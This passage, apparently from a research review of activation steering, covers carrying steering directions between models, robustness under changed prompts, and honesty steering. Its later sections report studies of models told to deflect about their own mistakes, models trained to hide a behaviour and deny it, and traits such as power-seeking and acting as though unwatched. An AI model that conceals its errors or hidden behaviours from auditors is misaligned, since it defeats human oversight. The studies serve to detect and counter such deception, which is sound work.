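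They also tried choosing which predicted tokens to keep. At each pass, they deleted each one in turn, measured how much the sentiment score fell, and favoured tokens that supported the target. In Dream, this raised the score from 0.30 to 0.71 without a steering vector, apparently far more than the vector had, but the same classifier had guided the choice and scored the result. On a separate classifier, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.40 by choosing tokens, 0.37 with the vector, and 0.59 with both.

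A fixed vector may not work well when the model keeps revising its text. *TRACESTEER* (2026), a method for reducing false statements, builds a new vector at each pass from the model's previous draft and current activations.

### Speech-language models

A speech-language model takes recorded speech and written instructions, and answers in text. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, searched Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal for directions that represent tasks such as transcription. They paired the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, then took the mean difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. Using the same recordings in both sets cancels out the effects of the speaker and the spoken words.

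Steering worked best in layers 10 to 16, the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio. Steering the audio positions as well as the text positions lowered the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, from 14.9% to 8.4%.

They compared the transcription vector with a random vector of equal length at the same layer. The error rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody spoke:

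| Steering in Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, no written instruction (%) | Word error rate, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9 | 4.18 |
| Random vector | 196.7 | 4.31 |
| Transcription vector | 8.35 | 3.75 |

The vector carries information about the task, but a written instruction alone worked better than the vector alone. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings in several languages, a vector found using only LibriSpeech worked about as well as one found using Common Voice itself.

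Steering worked less consistently for captioning sounds. In Qwen2-Audio, steering alone gave a standard caption score of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for a written instruction. In Phi-4-Multimodal, steering alone gave 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the instruction. Qwen2-Audio already tends to describe a recording when it has no instruction, so the vector may have mostly strengthened that tendency.

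## Moving a direction from one model to another

Carrying an existing direction over to another model requires only text that both models can process and a way to convert one model's activations into the other's. Finding the direction again would also require contrasting examples and a receiver model that shows both behaviours. A carried direction usually has a weaker effect, however. In the most careful comparison, carried directions kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiver's own directions.

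### Why copying fails, and when it can work

Separately trained networks have different axes because a network's outputs do not depend on which axes it uses. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that multiplying every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the later blocks are adjusted to undo the multiplication.

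A direction copied between two such networks is therefore little better than a random one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the copied vector would be nearly perpendicular to the second network's direction for the same concept.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are the main exception. Fine-tuning often changes the base model's weights only slightly, so the axes mostly stay the same. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) rely on this when they subtract a base model's activations from those of its post-trained version. The subtraction would be meaningless if the axes had moved, but the resulting directions improved other models' performance in mathematics.

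Before copying a vector between related models, it helps to run both on the same text, subtract each model's average activation, and check that the matching activations have a high cosine similarity. Even if the similarity is high, thresholds need to be measured again, because fine-tuning can change how strongly a concept is normally present.

### Fitting a map

For models without a common ancestor, the usual procedure has six steps:

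1. Pair a source layer with a receiver layer. Sadeghi and Becker used the layer about 44% of the way through each model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, chose the receiver layer whose activations were most closely correlated with the source layer's.
2. Run the same neutral text through both models and record their activations at matching points. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the end of each passage is the safest point to use.
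3. Fit a matrix M and an offset b so that h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where h_A is the source's activation and h_B is the receiver's.
4. Multiply the source direction by M, leave out b, and scale the result to length one.
5. Choose a new steering strength in the receiver. Even with pushes proportional to activation length, Sadeghi and Becker needed a multiplier ten times smaller in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen for a similar side effect.
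6. Run the usual controls and, if possible, compare the result with a direction found in the receiver itself.

Step 3 usually needs a penalty on large weights, because M has so many of them. Ridge regression minimises

Σ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the texts and α sets the size of the penalty. When Llama 3.1 8B is the source, each row of M has 4,096 weights. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs to 12,800 texts, only about three for each weight in a row, and half of those texts were the first halves of the others.

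The maps predicted 48–70% of the variance in the receiver's activations on new, neutral encyclopaedia sentences, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map can therefore fit neutral sentences well but the relevant texts poorly, so it is better to measure the fit on both.

Chen and colleagues tested their maps more directly, by feeding the converted activations into the receiver's remaining layers and measuring how well the receiver predicted the next token. Mapping activations from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B raised the larger model's prediction loss by 39%, while mapping them the other way raised the smaller model's loss by 8%. Converting the 2B model's activations to the 9B model's space and back raised the 2B model's loss by less than 1%, so a successful round trip is weak evidence that the outward map works.

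A map from a narrow model to a wide one also can't reach all of the wide model's space. If the source has 2,304 dimensions and the receiver has 3,584, the mapped directions all lie in a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the receiver's space, so the map can't reproduce any part of the receiver's own direction that lies outside that subspace.

### One rule for pushing and another for reading

Sadeghi and Becker carry steering directions and probes by different rules. A steering direction is a displacement. If the source's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, its converted version moves from

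M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b

which is a change of Mδ. The offset appears on both sides and cancels, so a displacement δ becomes Mδ.

A probe w computes a score w·h_A. To compute the same score from the receiver's activation, one first has to convert that activation back, using a reverse map h_A ≈ N h_B + b′. The score is then

w·(N h_B + b′) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·b′

so the probe becomes Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. The last term shifts every score by the same amount. Sadeghi and Becker fit N separately, because M has no inverse when the two models' activations differ in length.

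Suppose each model has two-dimensional activations and M is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first number and halves the second. The reverse map is diag(0.5, 2). For the vector (1, 1), the displacement rule gives (2, 0.5) and the probe rule gives (0.5, 2). Their cosine similarity is 2/4.25, or 0.47, so they are about 62 degrees apart. The probe gives more weight to the second number because the map halves it, so a change in that number corresponds to a change twice as large in the source.

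Choosing the wrong rule can eliminate a direction's effect. Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean differences to Llama and Qwen. The transferred vectors had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own directions under the displacement rule, but between −13% and 7% under the probe rule.

### What this means for clamping

Neither Sadeghi and Becker nor Chen and colleagues draw the consequence for clamping, so what follows is an inference from the algebra and not a tested method. A carried clamp needs two vectors, d = Mv for pushing and p = Nᵀv for reading, where v is the source's steering direction. If the clamp held the source's reading at c, the receiver's version is

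h_B ← h_B + d(c′ − p·h_B)/(p·d)

with the converted threshold c′ = c − v·b′. For activation capping, the same update applies only when p·h_B is below c′.

In the worked example, the source activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a reading of 4 along (1, 1). The receiver's versions are (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), and the probe (0.5, 2) still gives both a reading of 4. Using the displacement (2, 0.5) for reading as well would give 12.25 and 4.75, so a floor of 8 would push only the second activation.

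With both vectors, clamping at 6 moves (6, 0.5) to (8, 1). The same clamp in the source model gives (4, 2), which M maps to (8, 1). If the map also had an offset of (1, 0), every reading in the receiver would be 0.5 higher, so the threshold would have to rise from 6 to 6.5.

If the map is a rotation, one vector is enough, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Nᵀ then equals M, and both rules give the same vector. The threshold still needs adjusting for the offset and any overall difference in scale. A cosine similarity close to 1 between Mv and Nᵀv indicates that one vector is enough.

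Chen and colleagues transferred a clamp between models, using one mapped vector both to read the activation and to change it. They set the clamp's target value by running text that shows the wanted behaviour through the receiving model. This puts the target value on the right scale but does not correct the reading direction. It also makes transferring the vector much less convenient, because anyone with such text could usually find the receiving model's own direction too.

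### How much of the effect survives between families

Sadeghi and Becker carried mean differences between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The table gives each one's effect as a fraction of that of the receiver's own mean difference, at the same side effect on neutral text:

| Source and receiver | Truthfulness, displacement rule | Truthfulness, probe rule | Sentiment, displacement rule | Sentiment, probe rule |
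|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Under the correct rule, the transferred direction kept, on average, 58% of the effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness texts worst.

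These figures measure changes in the probabilities of answers and words, which may not change what a model writes. In a more practical test, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards a third concept, admitting that they did not know an answer, and counted how often this admission replaced a wrong answer the model had been unsure of. Each model's own direction raised the rate by 18 to 44 percentage points. Directions carried over from another model achieved 30–79% of that gain.

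Probes transferred better than steering directions, keeping 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy for truthfulness and sentiment. But the receiving models' own probes were already close to the maximum accuracy, which makes a moderate loss look small. On a scale without a ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79%, and they still beat the steering directions in nine of twelve comparisons. All twelve comparisons involve the same three models, so this is only a tendency.

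Cosine similarity was a poor test of whether a direction had transferred. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they produced about 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference seems to consist mostly of components unrelated to sentiment, which the carried directions lacked. A carried direction therefore needs a behavioural test even if its cosine similarity is low.

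A direction moved from another model can steer more strongly than the receiving model's own mean difference. Directions between the probe and the mean difference, moved from Llama and Gemma to Qwen, steered sentiment 10–20% more strongly than Qwen's mean difference. Qwen's own direction of the same type was 42% stronger than its mean difference. The moved directions therefore lost some of their effect in the transfer, but still outperformed Qwen's mean difference because they were a better type of direction.

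### Switching languages within one family

Chen and colleagues used their clamp to make Gemma 2 models answer English prompts in another language. They tried 20 languages and 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for six of the languages, and the average over all 20:

| Target language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, carried from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, carried from 2B |
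|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The carried vectors worked almost as well as the native ones for German and Spanish, but they barely worked for Czech. Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in the text used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. That text came from mostly English web pages, so it provided little data on how the two models represent Czech. Adding text from the relevant domain to the fitting set might help, even if the text is unlabeled.

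For French in the 9B model, the carried vector scored far better than the model's own, but the gap seems to come from a fault in part of the experiment. The 9B model's own vectors scored 9% or less for nine languages, from French to Romanian, which are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes. A real weakness is unlikely to follow alphabetical order, and the 2B model's own vectors scored 23–83% for the same languages.

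The comparison changes considerably without those nine languages. For the other eleven, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 54% and the carried ones 18%. In the 2B model, its own vectors averaged 49% and the carried ones 26%.

Transfer was weaker for directions that represent formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues computed these directions at the last token of a chat prompt, next to the special markers that separate the speakers' turns. The maps were fitted on ordinary web pages, which contain no such markers, so they never learned to convert activations at that position. For a chat model, it makes sense to fit the map on text in the chat format.

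They also used GPT-2 models to study which kinds of features transfer. They called a feature structural if it stayed active after another model rewrote a sentence to change its meaning but keep its form. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, so an average over many concepts can be a poor guide to the specific concept someone wants to steer.

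### Matching several layers at once

Pairing one source layer with one receiver layer may lose information. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a map that builds each layer's activation from a mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand prompts.

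The maps were tested on whether a converted activation was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to the real activation for any other prompt. The mixture passed 81–85% of the time, depending on whether the models were similar in depth. The same design with layers paired by relative depth passed 69–76% of the time. Limiting the mixture to one source layer made its results worse. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers.

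Activations aligned more closely within a model family. With layers paired by relative depth, alignment averaged 88% between Llama models and 67% from Llama to Qwen. The flexible map helped most between families. These results measure how well activations match, not how much steering effect is lost when a direction is moved from Llama to Qwen.

If the map between two models changes with the prompt, there is no fixed matrix to multiply a direction by. Sudakov and colleagues instead convert the receiver's activation into the source model's space, steer it there, and convert the resulting change back. In a test of steering refusals, this method had a stronger average effect than the other mapping methods on all three sets of prompts, with the receiver's own steering as the upper bound. The same procedure would suit a clamp, because the clamp would read the projection and compute the correction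 in the space where its threshold was set. With linear maps, the procedure reduces to the two-vector formula.

### Carrying a way of reasoning

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that a capability corresponds to a direction within a small part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model. They call this the Master Key Hypothesis and tested it first on step-by-step reasoning. To find the direction, they ran the source model on the same questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer, and took the difference in activations.

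They had far fewer questions than activation dimensions, too few to fit a full matrix, so they reduced each model's activations to a few main directions and fitted a small map between those. They added the mapped vector at every layer, then rescaled each activation to its original length.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and then on MATH, a set of competition problems:

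| Receiver | Source | Answer-only prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Answer-only prompt with carried direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 9.2 / 8.0 | 64.4 / 17.9 | 56.0 / 20.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0 / 16.0 | 77.3 / 26.8 | 74.4 / 31.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 10.0 / 9.7 | 53.8 / 15.3 | 63.4 / 15.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | 10.0 / 9.7 | 53.8 / 15.3 | 36.1 / 14.3 |
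| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.8 / 6.2 | 13.3 / 8.9 | 9.5 / 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 3.0 / 3.5 | 66.6 / 26.4 | 60.1 / 26.4 |

The transferred direction clearly has an effect, and the answers grew longer, as one would expect from step-by-step reasoning. But it did about as well as a short written instruction, which needs no second model and no map. The main comparisons also leave out the receiving model's own direction, which one could find by running the same two prompts through that model. So they show that transfer is possible, but not how much is lost in the process.

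Balasubramanian and colleagues found that moving a direction from a small model to a large one usually helped more than the reverse. In Chen and colleagues' language test, transfers from small to large models had the larger losses. The two results are compatible because Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the total gain, while the language test results can be compared with those from the receiving model's own vector. The step-by-step prompt also helped Gemma 2 9B far more than Gemma 2 2B, so the larger model probably gained more because it had more reasoning ability to bring out, not because the vector transferred better.

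Transferring a direction makes more sense when it can't be extracted from the receiving model as it stands. In their second experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, then added it to a base model of another size. Finding that direction in the receiving model would require post-training it first. Moving the direction from Qwen3 4B to the 14B base model raised accuracy on one mathematics test, AGIEval Math, from 61.1% to 71.3%, and accuracy on the three other tests rose by 4 to 7 points. All four models in this experiment received a step-by-step prompt, so these gains were in addition to any from the prompt.

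A general mathematics direction moved from the 14B model to the 4B base model lowered scores on two of the four tests and raised them on the other two. A direction computed from examples of each test raised scores on three of the four.

The steered 14B model also beat the post-trained 14B model on three of the four tests, but that comparison is doubtful. The post-trained 14B model scored lower than the post-trained 4B model on every test, which suggests that the test conditions lowered its scores. The steered model's gain over the base model is more reliable.

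### From language models to image models

The fitting procedure assumes that both models can process the same text, which an image classifier can't do. But the classifier's labels name objects that a language model also has words for, and Murphy and Brostow use these shared names to connect the two models.

One method starts by finding, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. To find it, the method measures how small changes at that layer affect the output, averaged over many passages. It then fits a rotation that maps one model's word directions to the other's. A rotation preserves the angles between directions and cannot stretch some of them more than others.

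The study first compared 23 language models from five families. If two models arrange their word directions in the same shape, each word should have the same neighbours in both. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, pairs from different families averaged 0.50 at the first block and 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced the score to almost zero. The models' output word vectors alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in those vectors, before considering what the layers do.

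They next fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words and steered with 300 others. The rotations achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. This figure compares the two maps and does not measure how much of the effect of the receiving model's own direction the transferred direction kept.

The finding matters for clamping because, with a true rotation, the same vector can both read the activation and push it. Sadeghi and Becker partly checked this on ordinary activations. Probes transferred with a rotation worked about as well as those transferred with the probe rule in ten of their twelve cases. In the other two, which transferred sentiment probes into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 86% and 91% for the probe rule. They did not test steering with the rotation. A rotation is therefore a reasonable first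 guess, but some pairs of models need separate vectors for reading and pushing.

Murphy and Brostow also transferred word directions into models that handle images. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL 2B, which answers questions about pictures. They had fitted the rotation on 1,446 other words. Adding the rotated direction to the activations for a photograph of a dog changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". The change affected only the part of the image where they added the direction. In the image generator SDXL, a transferred word direction overrode the prompt and changed the object in the picture.

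Both models were trained on images paired with text, which could explain why their directions match a language model's. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that were trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They fitted each rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. A direction from a language model raised the matching class's score above those of almost all other classes, and directions from the classifiers also steered the language models.

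These directions represent single words and objects, and Murphy and Brostow chose each one for its effect on a specific output. Honesty or a persona has no single word or class label by which to choose a direction, so success with "elephant" is little evidence that a rotation would transfer a direction for a behaviour equally well.

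## Testing whether steering survives a change of prompt

Steering can fail when the prompt changes, even in the model the direction came from. A deployer may rewrite the system prompt, or a user may ask for the opposite of what the steering is meant to do. The two most thorough studies of this problem got very different results. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering was uneven before the prompt changed and usually weaker afterwards. Herbster and colleagues (2026) found that a single honesty direction worked under hostile system prompts and in four other settings.

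### How to run the test

The test compares a direction found under the old prompt with one found under the new prompt:

1. Write variants of the base prompt that encourage the behaviour, discourage it, or give contradictory instructions about it.
2. Using the same questions each time, find a direction under the base prompt and another under each variant.
3. Scale the directions to the same length, so that none seems stronger just because it is longer.
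4. Under each variant, apply both the base direction and the variant's own direction to new questions, at several strengths.
5. Plot the behaviour score against strength and fit a straight line. Its slope is the steerability.

Tan and colleagues then divide one slope by the other to get the relative steerability:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here s(v, B) is the steerability of vector v under prompt B, v_A is the vector found under the old prompt, and v_B is the one found under the new prompt.

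Suppose that, under the new prompt, the new prompt's own vector gives behaviour scores of −3, −1 and 1 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, a slope of 2. At the same strengths, the old prompt's vector gives −2.2, −1 and 0.2, a slope of 1.2. The relative steerability is 1.2/2, or 0.6, so the old vector has 60% of the new vector's effect. If the old vector had a slope of 2.4 under its own prompt, its effect has halved. Part of that drop has nothing to do with the vector, because even the new prompt's own vector only has a slope of 2.

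The ratio is unreliable when the new prompt's own vector has little effect. A slope of 0.2 divided by one of 0.1 gives 2, which looks like excellent transfer even though both effects are small. Tan and colleagues therefore left out cases where the slope was below 0.25. The ratio also describes an average, which can hide individual inputs that move the wrong way, so these are worth counting too.

For a clamp, one can vary the set value or threshold instead of the multiplier, and compare the old clamp with one whose direction and threshold both come from the new prompt. A third clamp, with the old direction and a new threshold, would show whether the direction or the threshold had failed to transfer. Neither study made this comparison.

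### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are small and old by current standards, on 40 sets of two-choice questions. A language model wrote most of them. Each set covers one trait, such as seeking power, being interested in science or flattering the user.

They scored behaviour as the model's logit (its raw score for a token) for the answer that shows the trait minus its logit for the other answer. This difference is the log-odds of choosing the first answer over the second, so a steerability of 1 means that each extra unit of steering strength multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

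Each vector was the mean difference in activations between two groups of examples, computed at the answer token. Tan and colleagues added the vectors only at the last token of the prompt, at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen, with strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A strength of 1 adds the full mean difference.

They wrote five versions of the prompt for each trait. These are the versions for the belief that no humans are watching:

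| Version | System prompt | Text added before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A standard request to be helpful, honest and concise | None |
| User, encouraging | Standard | "You believe you are not being watched by humans." |
| User, discouraging | Standard | "You believe you are being watched by humans." |
| System, encouraging | "You believe you are not being watched by humans." | None |
| System, discouraging | "You believe you are being watched by humans." | None |

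They moved vectors from the base prompt to each user version. They also moved vectors from the encouraging system prompt to the discouraging user prompt, and from the discouraging system prompt to the encouraging user prompt. By these definitions, no single prompt contains both instructions, so the last two moves test a large change of prompt, not how a model responds to contradictory instructions.

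Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between the two prompts, where 1 means they rank the behaviours in the same order, was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompt, especially in Qwen, and some behaviours were far from the overall trend. A behaviour that steers well under one prompt will therefore probably steer under another, but the size of the effect may differ.

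Transfer also tended to be worse when the prompts made the unsteered model behave differently. The correlation between this difference and relative steerability was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, but the result is awkward because people often want steering when a prompt has pushed the model away from the behaviour they want.

The vectors changed more predictably than their effects did. The more unsteered behaviour differed between two prompts, the lower the cosine similarity between their vectors, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. But a low cosine similarity does not by itself show that transfer has failed, as is also the case for directions moved between models.

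*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) tested three models with prompts that requested one programming language or library while a vector steered them towards another. The vector could often compete with the instruction or override it when the target was common, such as Python or NumPy. It was weaker and less consistent for rarer targets such as Boost and CuPy. The effect's strength also varied between models, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it depended heavily on which of the two options the vector favoured.

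### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also measured steerability separately for each question and found that every behaviour had some questions with negative values. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions, even without a change of prompt. Some sets had two distinct clusters of questions, and steering had the reverse effect on one of them.

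The format of the answers explains part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B and, where relevant, "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for some formats than for others. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", while the preference between A and B varied by behaviour.

Suppose a vector has a slope of 2 when the wanted answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. The vector is largely pushing the model towards the letter A, although the average slope of 0.75 suggests moderate success. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for one letter would not fix this, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. Reporting the slope separately for each answer format at least makes the problem visible. In many of the sets, however, most of the variation was unrelated to answer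 format.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a more general explanation, which is that a small component of a steering vector may do disproportionate harm. They measure the curvature of the model's behaviour under small changes to the steering vector in each direction. Steering along the directions of sharpest curvature moved 53–100% of inputs the wrong way. These directions make up a small part of an ordinary mean-difference vector. Removing them typically shortened the vector by less than 3% and left its cosine similarity with the original above 0.974, but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four.

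### Which examples give a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the training examples that could show, before deployment, whether a vector will work reliably. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 question sets of the same kind. Steering again moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

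As well as agreement between the paired examples, they found that separation predicted reliable steering. They projected the activations onto the line between the two group averages and measured

d′ = (difference between the group averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

A higher d′ was associated with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way. Checking d′ takes little extra work, because finding the vector already requires recording the activations.

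Another quick check, from Braun's thesis, is to divide the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. The ratio is 1 if the differences all point the same way, and it rises if they point in different directions, because they then partly cancel out in the mean. It was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences were equally long, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be around 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least.

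*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested similar measures on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76. In artificial data where the true direction was known, the ratio mainly tracked how close the mean difference came to that direction. The paper also used only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the ratio predicts the quality of written answers.

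A high score on these measures can also mislead if it comes from how the training examples were written. Braun compared seven prompt formats for these examples, with or without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in, but kept the test questions in the same plain format. Instructions made the training differences agree much more closely, and with some instructed prompts, ten pairs of examples gave almost the same vector as 500. With the plain prompt, most behaviours needed about 150 pairs to give a similarly stable vector.

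But the stable vectors steered no more reliably. Steering moved 29–43% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt, and no type was clearly best. The vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, even though their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Agreement among examples is therefore much more useful for comparing behaviours under one type of prompt than for choosing between types, because a repeated instruction can make the examples look alike without improving the vector.

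### Steering against a hostile system prompt

Herbster and colleagues tested written answers instead of multiple choice, in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. The honest and hostile prompts differed only in a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. In the compassion test, the user described an emotional problem, and the hostile prompt told the model to be dismissive.

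They found each direction from 50 training scenarios and tested it on 112 new scenarios for honesty and 40 for compassion. Another language model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. The table gives both scores for steering that covered every token, using addition and the target and mirror rules described earlier, which act only on tokens below a boundary:

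| Prompt and steering | Llama, honesty / coherence | Qwen, honesty / coherence | Llama, compassion / coherence | Qwen, compassion / coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 / 95 | 94 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 83 / 95 |
| Hostile prompt, unsteered | 24 / 94 | 31 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 20 / 91 |
| Hostile prompt, addition | 75 / 89 | 80 / 93 | 78 / 87 | 71 / 95 |
| Hostile prompt, target rule | 77 / 87 | 66 / 92 | 75 / 91 | 77 / 95 |
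| Hostile prompt, mirror rule | 62 / 89 | 54 / 93 | 71 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

Steering recovered most of the lost compassion in both models, but honesty was harder to recover. In Qwen, the mirror rule closed only 37% of the gap between the hostile and honest prompts, while addition closed 78%. The scores are probably a little too high, because Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using results from the same test prompts.

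Because they had developed the target and mirror rules on these two traits, they also tested a third. They gave the models a new system prompt with instructions to insult people, then used a new direction to steer them away from toxicity. In Llama, steering raised the score for non-toxic answers from 20 to between 79 and 85, compared with 89 under a good prompt. In Qwen, the target and mirror rules raised it from 21 to 92 and 93, respectively, compared with 92 under the good prompt.

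### The cost in ability and repetition

A defence against hostile prompts would have to run all the time, including when the prompt is harmless. Herbster and colleagues therefore tested the steered models on ordinary tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, unsteered Llama scored 82.2%. Steering lowered its score by very different amounts:

| Steering in Llama | MMLU under honesty steering (%) | MMLU under compassion steering (%) |
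|---|---|---|
| Addition | About 69 | About 75 |
| Target rule | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The loss was worse on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, here the unsteered Llama. A 50% win rate would mean no loss. With honesty steering, Llama won about 42% of comparisons under the mirror rule but only about 9% under addition or the target rule.

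In Qwen, unlike in Llama, ordinary activations did not fall below the honesty boundary, and honesty steering with the target rule lowered MMLU by at most 0.6 points. The target rule also gave a higher honesty score than the mirror rule in Qwen, so it was the better choice there. In Llama, the mirror rule scored 15 points lower on honesty than the target rule but preserved far more of the model's ability.

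The toxicity results allow a fairer comparison of the rules with addition, because their effects on the trait were similar. In Llama, the target and mirror rules won 44–53% of AlpacaEval comparisons at every strength tried. Addition won 37% at a strength of 1 and 6% at a strength of 3, the setting that gave its score of 85 for non-toxicity. Herbster and colleagues measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29, but that small difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

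They also tested whether steering lasted through a conversation. A second copy of the model played a user who either asked about a different part of a concealed failure in each of five turns or sought emotional support over ten turns. All three methods kept honesty and compassion well above their levels under the hostile prompt alone. This shows that steering can keep counteracting an instruction, which is a different task from preventing a persona from drifting when there is no such instruction.

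Steering made the models repeat themselves more. Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, so they compared the steered models with unsteered ones. In Llama, addition caused the most repetition and the mirror rule the least.

Under compassion steering by addition, coherence also declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%. A single-turn test would have missed most of this.

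### The honesty direction in new settings

Herbster and colleagues then took the honesty direction to four settings that had played no part in finding it, using layers and strengths they had already chosen:

- MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.
- Among Us is a game in which two impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates. Steering applied only to the impostors.
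- AuditBench contains models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An AI investigator tries to find the behaviour, and steering is one of its tools.
- For the remaining setting, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated topics too. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. They then repeated the MASK test.

The results for Llama are:

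| Measure | Unsteered (%) | Target rule (%) | Mirror rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Among Us games won by crewmates | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| Hidden behaviours found in AuditBench | 42–44 | 83–91 | 83–91 |
| Honest answers on MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

The AuditBench range covers both rules and two groups of models. Qwen also improved in both settings where Herbster and colleagues tested it. Its MASK score rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with the target rule and to 76.0% with the mirror rule, and crewmates won more games.

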